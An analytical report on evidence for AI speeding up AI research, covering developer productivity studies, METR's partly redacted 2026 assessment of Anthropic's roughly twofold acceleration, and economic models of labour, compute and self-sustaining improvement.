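*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. Many programmers who appear not to use AI may use it privately, so the study matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active a year earlier. The table shows developers' average output after adopting each kind of AI tool (autocomplete, agents that work alongside them, and agents that work on their own) as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been.

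| Measure | Output with AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing changes or preparing a release. Using X for the earlier output, H for the human effort and equal weights for simplicity, the result Y is

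Y = (½X^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Demirer and colleagues estimate σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other, at 0.25, so ρ is −3. If X rises 2.8 times while H stays the same, Y rises by 24%. Even unlimited X would raise Y by only 26%, because people can't review and release the code any faster. The model is similar to Amdahl's law, except that a faster early stage also makes the human effort after it slightly more productive.

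A count of releases may understate the gain if each release now contains more. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. New apps became more common in most of them, but use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise in any. Developers may be making apps that few people want, or users may need more time to find them. The study provides little evidence about software that companies build for their own use, which includes most of what a research engineer writes.

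### What applies to frontier labs

The 19% slowdown was measured with models too old for the result to apply to lab staff now. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in the trial, had a time horizon of about an hour, compared with 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview a year later, and lab staff often use models that the public doesn't have. The labs also use AI far more heavily than the company that He and colleagues studied. Its developers spent an average of $856 a month on Claude Code in April 2026, while the median researcher at OpenAI uses over $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, or roughly 15 times as much over a month of 21 working days. The company's heaviest users made the largest gains, but this may be because productive people use AI more.

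Some features of the labs' code suggest larger gains than these studies found. AI raised output by 44% in the company's projects that began in 2022 or later, compared with a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so most of its code is fairly new. Research engineers also write a lot of code for single experiments. Missing documentation, which counted against the agents in METR's reviews, matters much less in that code. But like the developers in the first trial, research engineers know their own systems well and rely on a lot of unwritten knowledge.

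The work after coding also differs at a lab, where part of the delay comes from a shortage of compute, which faster review wouldn't fix. The exact multiples from He and Demirer therefore don't apply to labs, but a large increase in code can still lead to a much smaller increase in results.

Outsiders can study some lab engineers' work through public code. Epoch AI examined 7,524 merged pull requests in OpenAI's public repository for Codex and asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer would have needed to write each one without AI. This avoids asking staff to judge their own speed, but it relies on the AI models' estimates. Calculating the speedup would also require knowing the hours the engineers actually spent, which a public repository doesn't record.

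A trial inside a lab would avoid most of these problems, but the lab's staff would probably be even less willing to work without AI than METR's volunteers. A lab could instead give a new internal model to a randomly chosen half of its engineers for a few weeks. The other half would keep using the previous model, so the trial would measure the gain over that model rather than over no AI at all.

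## METR's assessment of AI acceleration inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out whether the company was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any change came from AI. They relied on interviews and company records instead of an experiment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the current acceleration comes from AI. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the argument.

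### What METR could see

The assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

METR's list of what it saw, which thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes, covers most of what a lab knows about its own progress:

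- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and what agents spent on them
- the history of efficiency gains in pre-training and reinforcement learning
- training compute in many areas
- headcount, and which staff contributed to which gains
- lines of code, pull requests and spending on agents
- staff surveys, by team, of how much AI helps
- documents about research that AI had done autonomously

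METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff.

Comparing models' scores and training compute shows whether a better model came from better methods or only from a bigger training run. Outsiders can rarely do this because labs seldom publish training compute. In May, METR advised Anthropic to track how efficient its training methods were becoming, and in the autumn METR saw the historical figures.

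Anthropic held back a few items that it considered too sensitive, and some topics were off limits in the interviews for the same reason. METR also depended on the company's help to interpret what it saw. The two Anthropic researchers it worked with most closely collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on METR's work. METR believes they know more than anyone else at the company about measuring acceleration. Without them METR might have misread the records, but their choices may also have influenced its conclusions.

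### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information. But METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions about risk and to disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what they covered.

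Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would give rivals "a roadmap" and worsen the risks that METR is worried about. This is a good argument for keeping methods secret, since a competitor that learned which change to reinforcement learning had produced a large gain could copy it. It is a weaker argument for withholding a bare growth rate, which would help outsiders check the size of the speedup without showing anyone how to achieve it.

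Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the report, because it was planning to sell shares to the public later in November. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* says the offering could be the biggest ever. Rapid progress might attract investors but also alarm regulators, so it is hard to guess whether the company would prefer the acceleration to look large or small.

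Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains that the public got the conclusion without the evidence. thezvi thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine it. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

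### Comparing two growth rates

The main evidence that METR could publish is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. An index of this kind gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, then finds the values that best fit the actual results. In its simplest form, a model's expected result on a benchmark is

result = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit better scores 73%, three units better 95% and four units better 98%, so going from 95% to 98% counts as much as going from 50% to 73%. The index can keep rising while the percentages on older benchmarks flatten, but it is sensitive to errors near 100%, where a few faulty questions can hide a whole unit of progress.

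METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = growth per year since October 2025 / growth per year before

If the best score had been rising by 15 points a year and then rose by 28.5 points the next year, the acceleration would be 1.9. The same gain would have taken 1.9 years at the old pace, which is why METR says Anthropic made roughly two years of historical progress in one.

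The estimate depends on which models and methods go into it.

| Calculation | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7× |
| METR, Anthropic's models including unreleased ones | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| METR, range across other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9× |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not surprise it |

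The interval is wide partly because only a handful of models set a new record in a single year, so changing one model's score by a few points noticeably changes the slope. At 1.1×, the bottom of METR's range, there would be hardly any acceleration. The extremes are less likely than the middle, but they show how much the estimate depends on choices of method.

The 1.4× for all developers is harder to dismiss. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations for the gap. One is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress. If its true earlier growth was about a third higher than its scores showed, the 1.9× falls to 1.4×. The other is that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. In that case the competitors' scores would be misleading, and Anthropic's record might be the better guide to real progress.

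METR also sees reasons to think Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually low, which would make later growth look fast. The shift to reasoning models may have distorted the comparison. Epoch AI found that reasoning models' scores improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models' on the three measures that showed acceleration. METR's earlier period, from March 2024 to October 2025, includes the months when labs were moving to reasoning models. If Anthropic's scores rose by 10 points a year before the change and 20 points a year after it, the average would be about 15. Growth of 28.5 points a year would then be 1.9 times the average but only 1.4 times the rate Anthropic had already reached. Epoch AI also found a one-off jump at the change, which would have the opposite effect by raising the earlier average.

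AECI also measures only part of what a lab wants from its models, because its tasks are specified well enough for a program or a language model to grade. NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports METR's concern that progress on "messy" tasks may not have sped up as much. This fits METR's tests of longer tasks, in which models did worse when no automatic score was available. On the other hand, METR says that growth in AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, and that some growth rates may have risen further in recent months. METR gives these reasons in its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German.

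### Why unreleased models raised the estimate

According to Infobae, Anthropic's estimate of 1.7× in the Haiku 5.5 system card was lower than METR's because METR added new models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express lists three by codename. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

Models that finished training several months after Claude Mythos Preview help to distinguish a faster pace from a single jump, and thezvi thinks they rule out the single jump. Looking only at public models, thezvi says, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a sudden improvement and the pace was otherwise unchanged. If the old pace was 15 points a year and Mythos Preview added a one-time gain of 6 points, the best score would rise by 21 points in the year after October 2025. That looks like an acceleration of 1.4×, but growth would return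 to 15 points the next year. If the pace itself had nearly doubled, scores would keep rising by 28.5 points a year.

The increase from 1.7× to 1.9× is small enough that the choice of dates could matter. Models are released some time after their training ends, so a trend that dated public models by release and internal ones by the end of training would place the newest scores too early. If the newest model would have come out a month later, the gain of 28.5 points took 13 months, not 12, and the acceleration falls from 1.9× to about 1.75×. Using the same kind of date for every model avoids the problem.

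Even if the dates make some difference, outsiders who rely on public models will tend to notice a change in the pace of progress late. A lab can use a model in its own research for months before anyone else can test it, and according to METR, the fastest recent progress was in such models.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's guess is that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, with substantial uncertainty. This doesn't mean that AI does 80% of the research, or that progress would fall by 80% without it. The figure refers to the extra growth above the earlier rate. If a is the acceleration and s is the share of it that comes from AI, the lab's speed relative to its speed without that extra help is

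a / (1 + (1 − s) × (a − 1))

If a is 1.9 and s is 0.8, Anthropic would still be progressing at 1.18 times its old pace without AI's additional help. That help therefore makes progress about 1.6 times as fast. Over METR's whole range for a, from 1.3 to 3, the speedup is between about 1.2 and 2.1 times. A comparison with no AI at all would give a slightly higher number, because Anthropic's engineers were already using AI in the earlier period.

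METR could confidently rule out one other explanation for the faster progress, that Anthropic's training compute had started growing faster. Compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain the change only if its growth had sped up. METR thinks that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has increased since.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current pace. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted report. Without those reasons, an outsider can't tell whether METR traced particular gains to AI or mostly ruled out other explanations. The second method would be weaker, since a company can improve for many reasons at once, including better ideas from its staff.

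METR's conclusion is worth taking seriously partly because METR had reason to expect otherwise. It wrote in its summary that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because improvements get harder to find and progress depends heavily on growing compute. After seeing the internal data, most of the project staff came to believe that progress had roughly doubled, though significant disagreement remained within the team.

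Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far. METR saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. According to McCandlish's summary of the findings, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If it could, the number of capable researchers would no longer limit how many ideas the company could pursue.

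### The staff polls

METR gave little weight to the Slack polls of about 12x because staff had answered with little effort and individual gains don't translate directly into company-wide gains. An answer of "12 times" could mean that an engineer's last script took five minutes instead of an hour, or that they started 12 times as many experiments in a week. The wording of the question also matters. In METR's spring survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. If Anthropic staff were reporting speed and the same ratio applied to them, a 12x gain in speed would correspond to roughly 6 to 8 times the value. This also assumes that they judge their own speed correctly, which METR's 2025 trial and the review of an earlier Anthropic survey in METR (2026) give reasons to doubt.

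The rise in the poll results may be more informative than their level. If people overestimate by about the same factor each time, the doubling since Claude Mythos 5 still suggests that AI became much more useful over those months. But staff may have given higher estimates because they had heard that the new model was much better.

METR makes only the modest claim that interviews and surveys are consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. Cotra finds the match more striking because her rough calculation suggests that researchers would need to work about ten times as fast to produce such a doubling, though she calls that figure very uncertain. Agreement between an uncertain model and a quick poll adds little to the case, especially as METR's 1.9× comes from benchmark scores rather than staff opinion.

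### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's set of rules for handling risks as its models become more capable. The version that took effect in July 2026 includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". By Cotra's summary, Anthropic meets it when both of these conditions hold:

1. The company observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to run twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
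2. It is plausible that the cause is AI automating the research, and not faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic's public statements moved towards this threshold over three months. In its August risk report, the company put the speedup below two, though Benzinga (2026) reports that it had become less confident in this judgement, partly because its most concrete tests were saturated. The private version that METR read was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

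METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This is a fair criticism, because a reader of the public report could reasonably have imagined a speedup of 1.3 or 1.5 times, well short of the threshold.

Later estimates were lower than 1.97 but did not settle the matter. thezvi reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, put the speedup at 1.5 times or more. The Haiku 5.5 card put it at about 1.7. In the week of METR's report, Anthropic wrote in its filing for the share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A company selling shares has to disclose serious risks to investors, so the statement is probably more cautious than Anthropic's best estimate.

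Cotra believes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, based on METR's report and her reading of the policy. She describes the earlier rate as that of the previous twelve months, whereas METR measured it from March 2024. If progress was already speeding up before October 2025, measuring from a later date would give a higher earlier rate and so a smaller acceleration.

Two points support her view. METR's best estimate is about two times, and the second condition requires only that AI be a plausible cause. METR thinks AI is the main cause, so that condition seems to be met. On this reading, it doesn't matter that AI's own contribution is closer to 1.6 times than to two, because the first condition concerns the total speed.

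The first condition is less certain. It refers to the fastest sustained rate, while METR's earlier rate is an average over 19 months. If Anthropic sustained a faster pace during part of that period, before AI was helping much, the ratio would be lower than 1.9. The policy also refers to overall progress, while AECI measures progress on tasks that are easy to grade. The threshold of two is close to the middle of METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the benchmark data alone can't show whether Anthropic is above or below it. The public evidence better supports the claim that Anthropic is at about the threshold than the claim that it is clearly past it. The redacted evidence, all of which Anthropic's own researchers have seen, may be more decisive.

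### Limits on further acceleration, and Anthropic's reply

METR also looked for bottlenecks that would stop progress from continuing over the next 12 months. It saw no evidence of a significant one in new methods, training compute, compute for experiments, or data, so it sees a significant risk that better models will speed up the research further. METR has limited confidence in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information. thezvi notes that the analysis itself is redacted.

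The finding is limited because a company could have enough compute to maintain its current pace but not enough to double it again. The absence of visible bottlenecks is also weak evidence of how large the next gain will be.

Forecasters outside the companies had mostly expected less. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one. thezvi was not surprised, and thinks anyone who was had been ignoring what the labs were already saying. He wants the US Congress to subpoena the full report, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. Lawmakers could then examine the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors, which would address part of the company's objection to publishing it.

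McCandlish, who is also the company's responsible scaling officer, said that METR had complete independence and that many of its conclusions match his own. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but thought it "hard to say exactly how much". He also promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress, along with where it stands against the Responsible Scaling Policy and new steps on safety and security. The analysis would be most useful if it gave the yearly growth in training efficiency alongside AECI, because readers could then check one measure against the other.

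## How faster coding turns into faster AI progress

Faster coding speeds up only part of an engineer's week, and faster engineers still need chips to test their ideas. A few simple models from computer science and economics estimate how much AI progress speeds up given these limits. Most of the models' inputs are guesses, so they can't establish the size of the speedup, but they are useful for checking whether the published figures are consistent.

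### Amdahl's law

Take a job that lasts one unit of time, of which a fraction p is coding. If coding becomes s times faster, the coding part shrinks to p/s and the rest still takes 1 − p. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and spends 20 of them coding. If coding becomes eight times faster, it takes 2.5 hours and the whole week's work takes 22.5, so the engineer works 1.78 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the other 20 hours would remain, so the engineer could never work more than twice as fast. The gains shrink as coding gets faster, and going from 8x to 16x raises the overall speedup only from 1.78 to 1.88. An engineer who spent 80% of the week coding before the speedup would gain more, working 3.3 times as fast with 8x faster coding and up to five times as fast in the limit.

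The law assumes that the mix of work stays the same, so each piece of code still needs as much reading, planning and discussion as before. Under that assumption, an engineer's code output rises by the same 1.78 times as everything else and can never more than double. But lines merged per engineer at Anthropic have risen eightfold. Either engineers now do a different mix of work, or many of the new lines are worth less than the old ones.

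### From lines of code to researcher uplift

Kwa tries to infer uplift from the eightfold rise. He treats a researcher's output as the product of code and everything else the researcher does:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

If the amount of code rises M times and other work stays the same, the uplift is M^β, where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M at 8 and β at 0.5, the uplift is √8, or about 2.83. This is higher than Amdahl's ceiling of 2 because, in this formula, extra code has some value even when other work doesn't increase. For instance, a researcher can test the same idea in more ways, though each further test adds less.

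Kwa set β to 0.5 because that was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. The choice matters, since the same formula gives an uplift of 1.9x if β is 0.3 and 4.3x if β is 0.7.

Faster coding may also change how researchers divide their time. They might spend more of it coding because each hour achieves more, or less because they soon have all the code they can use. The outcome depends on how easily code can replace other work, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Kwa calculated what an eightfold rise in code would imply for different values of σ, assuming researchers divide their time in the most productive way.

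| σ | Coding speed per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114× | 3.5% | 2.56× |
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

The uplift hardly changes with σ. When σ is low, researchers spend little time coding, so they must code extremely fast to produce eight times as many lines, and the speed frees many hours for other work. When σ is high, they code nearly all day, so a modest gain in speed is enough. Kwa considers the top row implausible, because Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than 3.5% of their time coding. He also notes that the results agree so closely partly by luck, because 8 is close to e² (about 7.4), and that other multiples would give a wider spread.

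AI probably speeds up writing a throwaway script more than writing code that could ruin a large training run. Kwa therefore assumed that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. Researchers who used to split their coding time equally between the two would now write low-stakes code 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast. This assumption lowers the uplift from his basic estimate of 2.83x to between 2.33x and 2.66x, depending on that split. His central estimate is about 2.5x from coding agents alone. If AI also made everything else 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise to 3.22x.

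### Objections to Kwa's estimate

These estimates count a line of code written in 2026 as equal to one written in 2024, but AI models tend to write longer code for the same purpose. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers had tasks both with and without AI, and their code changes were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long with it. Dividing the eightfold rise in code by 1.83, Kwa's rough central figure for this extra length, gives a 4.4-fold rise and an uplift of 1.84x to 2.08x.

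Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it. It rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times the old level over the next two quarters, though the newer models didn't seem much wordier. This is good evidence that wordiness didn't drive the later growth, but that growth could still have been largely code with little value. Kwa's colleagues at METR, for example, now have AI diagram every dependency between a project's tasks, or redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check.

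Nate Rush, one of those colleagues, thinks Kwa draws too strong a conclusion from one metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of what remains is nearly worthless, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times, and Kwa's formula gives an uplift of about 1.6x. Rush is also less sure than Kwa about whom the average covers. Anthropic counts everyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months, so the figure can change as people start or stop coding.

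Readers who replied to Kwa raised further doubts. One suspected that most of the new code goes into products such as Claude Code, which makes business sense but doesn't improve the next model. Another, who works with coding agents, said their team could test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before. A third suggested measuring wordiness by having a model delete every needless line from samples of human and AI code and comparing how much is left, which Anthropic could do cheaply.

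The main disagreement is about how to interpret researchers' choices. Kwa infers from the volume of code that it must be worth the time people spend on it, because otherwise they would do something else. A sceptic can argue instead that the extra code can't be that valuable, so people must be spending their time badly. METR's 2025 trial gives the sceptic some support, since developers kept choosing AI on tasks where it slowed them down. Kwa acknowledges that people may write more code simply because it has become more fun. Rush's numbers are also guesses, but none is extreme. The eightfold rise is therefore better evidence for an uplift between 1.5x and 3x than for a minimum of 2x.

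### Labour and experiment compute

Even an exact figure for researcher uplift wouldn't show how much faster a lab makes algorithmic gains, or compute multipliers. Finding them takes both research labour and chips for experiments, and the usual model multiplies the two:

pace of algorithmic gains = labour^a × experiment compute^(1−a)

The exponent a measures how strongly labour affects the pace of AI progress. If the chips available for experiments grow only as they would have anyway, an uplift of U multiplies that pace by U^a. If a is 0.5, researchers have to work four times as fast to double the pace.

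Kwa uses Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that the exponent a is roughly 0.55. At that value, an uplift of 2.83x would speed up research by 1.77x, and doubling the pace of research would take an uplift of 3.52x. This is how Kwa reconciles his own estimate with Anthropic's statement in April that AI's effect on its overall progress was "well short of" a doubling.

The same formula helps explain the dispute between Anthropic and Redwood Research over staff productivity. Anthropic estimates that doubling its progress would take an uplift of around 40x, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.19, whereas Redwood's guess of 5x corresponds to 0.43. They disagree mainly about how much a lab with a fixed supply of chips gains from faster thinking and coding.

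### Cotra's calculation

Cotra works backward from METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled and asks how much faster its researchers must be working.

A model's overall capability depends on its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the accumulated compute multipliers from better algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, the two add. If each contributes one unit of progress a year, the total is two. To double the total to four while training compute still adds one, algorithmic gains must add three, three times their old pace. If algorithms had supplied two thirds of the old progress, algorithmic progress would have to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra considers 2.5x to 3x reasonable, and widens the range to 2–3x because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

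Published growth rates give similar answers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that training compute has grown fourfold to fivefold a year, and that yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency range from threefold for pre-training alone to tenfold for the whole process. Algorithmic gains would have to go about 3.4 times as fast with the threefold figure and about 2.7 times as fast with the tenfold figure. But if AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, the part due to AI is nearer the bottom of Cotra's range.

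She then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, which sets the exponent a to 0.5. The required uplift is then the square of the speedup in algorithmic gains, so a 2–3x speedup requires a 4–9x uplift. This result depends heavily on the value of a.

| Speedup in algorithmic gains | Uplift needed, a = 0.3 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10× | 4× | 2.7× |
| 2.5× | 21× | 6× | 4× |
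| 3× | 39× | 9× | 5× |

Depending on the value of *a*, researchers might need to work four times or 21 times as fast to get the same 2.5x speedup, and nobody has measured *a* well enough to tell which column is right.

Cotra's last adjustment accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A lab that makes progress faster also uses up the easy improvements faster, so each further gain takes more work. Labs used to make up for this by hiring people and buying chips at a steady rate. To keep up a faster pace without buying chips faster, a lab needs its labour to grow faster, and since hiring hasn't sped up much, AI's uplift has to keep rising. Cotra therefore raises her estimate for today to about 10x, though she says that substantially more or less is plausible.

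The adjustment could be much larger than that. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), use a standard equation from the economics of innovation, which can be written as

growth rate of A = k × R^λ / A^b

where A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort, k is a constant, λ sets how much extra effort helps and b sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate is that λ and b are about equal, so that a lab needs twice the research effort to keep up its pace once its algorithms are twice as efficient.

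Suppose both are 1 and efficiency used to triple every year. After three months at 2.5 times the old pace, the lab's algorithms are 1.5 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. Keeping up that pace then takes 2.5 × 1.5, or about 3.8 times, the research effort. If a is 0.5, that requires a labour uplift of 14x. After six months, it requires more than 30x. Anthropic's faster pace has already lasted about a year, though AI's part in it grew over that time. Unless uplift is far higher than even its staff believe, either good ideas aren't getting harder to find as quickly as assumed here, or some of the benchmark gains came from other sources, such as better data.

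Cotra's 10x is also a demanding standard because it means each researcher gets ten days of work done per day, which she compares to being in a time warp. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people, since ten people can't write one paper ten times as fast. Running ten agents in parallel is more like having ten assistants than having ten times as much time.

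### If compute and labour can't replace each other

Multiplying labour by compute assumes that enough labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Whitfill and Wu (2025), drops this assumption. It uses the same formula that Demirer and colleagues applied to software releases, but with labour and research compute as the two inputs, so σ measures how easily one can replace the other. At σ = 1, the formula reduces to labour multiplied by compute. Below 1, increasing one input raises output only up to a limit unless the other also increases.

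With equal weights and no extra compute, a 2.5x speedup needs an uplift of 6x at σ = 1 and about 12x at σ = 0.7. At σ = 0.5 no uplift is enough, because the formula takes the same form as Amdahl's law and caps the speedup at 2x. Researchers working ten times as fast would speed up progress by only 1.8x. As σ approaches zero, faster researchers add nothing unless chips were plentiful to begin with. If σ is that low, Anthropic could not have got algorithmic gains 2.5 times as fast from faster thinking and coding alone. Its agents would also have had to get more out of each chip-hour, for example by catching a bug before a run started or stopping a hopeless run early.

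Researchers often say that compute is the constraint. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most of the AI researchers said that if AI could supply plentiful research labour, the time needed to run experiments would be the main limit on faster progress. One said that there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. Growth rates suggest otherwise. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year and the world's AI chips about 3.3-fold. If labour and chips could not replace each other, the slower growth in staff should now be holding back the work, and extra labour should help a lot.

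Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive and suggest that labs randomly vary how much labour and compute teams get. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If the managers expected almost no extra progress from doubling staff alone but a lot from doubling both, σ would be low.

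### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

Better models speed up research, which produces better models. If each round of this loop is stronger than the last, progress can keep accelerating without any help from outside. By Cotra's naive extrapolation, that would lead to superintelligence within a year. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration and define it as one that continues with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. It happens when

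r × e × c > 1

Here r is the return to research, which compares growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in research effort. The second factor, e, is how much research effort rises for each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and c is how many points the index rises as algorithms get more efficient.

They set r to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set c to 6.5 based on how scores rise with training compute, which means that raising the score by one point takes algorithms that are roughly 15% more efficient. With r at 1, the next improvements then take about 15% more research effort. The loop sustains itself only if the better model supplies at least that much extra effort, so the threshold for e is 1/6.5, or about 15% per point.

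To estimate e, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear uplift with the earlier model, and for the end point they use the 4x uplift that Anthropic's staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the product of the three factors a little under 0.6. A 10% improvement in algorithms would then lead to a further improvement of about 6%, then about 3%, and so on until the effect died out.

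Even the 9% is probably too high. Staff tend to overestimate their uplift, as Cunningham and colleagues accept, and research effort rises less than researchers' speed because experiments also need compute. With a = 0.5, a 4x labour uplift only doubles research effort, or adds about 4% per point. But the average since early 2025 may hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues think e has been increasing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

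An acceleration could also start and then fade. AI may improve only some of the methods that go into a model. If agents can make a step more efficient and that step uses half the compute in a training run, cutting its compute to zero would only double the efficiency of the whole run (Amdahl's law). Some researchers say that agents working alone find only the low-hanging fruit. In response, *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. Some methods also help only in larger training runs, so a lab that found them quickly would still have to wait for the chips. And progress might accelerate on tasks that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, without spreading to messier work.

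### What METR's later finding changes

METR published its assessment of Anthropic seven weeks after the September version of this calculation. Cunningham and Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, work at METR. The finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores are rising 1.9 times as fast as before doesn't alone show that the loop has passed the threshold for self-amplification, because each new model can give research a large push even if the loop multiplies its effect by only 0.6. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which builds a similar model, makes the same distinction, because rapid progress can occur without self-amplification and a lab can enter the self-amplifying range before any acceleration is visible.

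In the autumn polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift at 12x, which changes the inputs. If their newest model scored no higher than Opus 4.8, this would imply about 16% per point, just over the threshold. But the newest model almost certainly scores higher. If it scored 25 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figure would be 10%, or about 5% after allowing for compute.

The recent change in the polls matters more than the average. Staff estimates doubled from about 6x to 12x within a few months, but a doubling passes the threshold only if the two models are less than 4.5 points apart on the index. The index is rising 28 points a year, roughly twice its earlier pace, so it gains 4.5 points in about two months. The polls therefore suggest that the loop may be getting close to the threshold, but only if taken at face value.

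The return to research, r, is also uncertain. Calculating it from two growth rates works only while progress is steady, and METR's finding implies that Anthropic's progress isn't. If algorithmic gains have sped up more than research effort, r is higher. If r were 1.5, the threshold would fall to 10% per point, close to the original estimate of 9%. But effort may also have grown quickly, which would make r lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report in July that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If r were 0.7, the threshold would be 22%.

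METR's evidence therefore makes a self-sustaining acceleration more plausible than it looked in September, but doesn't show that one has begun. According to a July note about the paper (METR 2026), Cunningham and Whitfill thought the calibration was "very loose" and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

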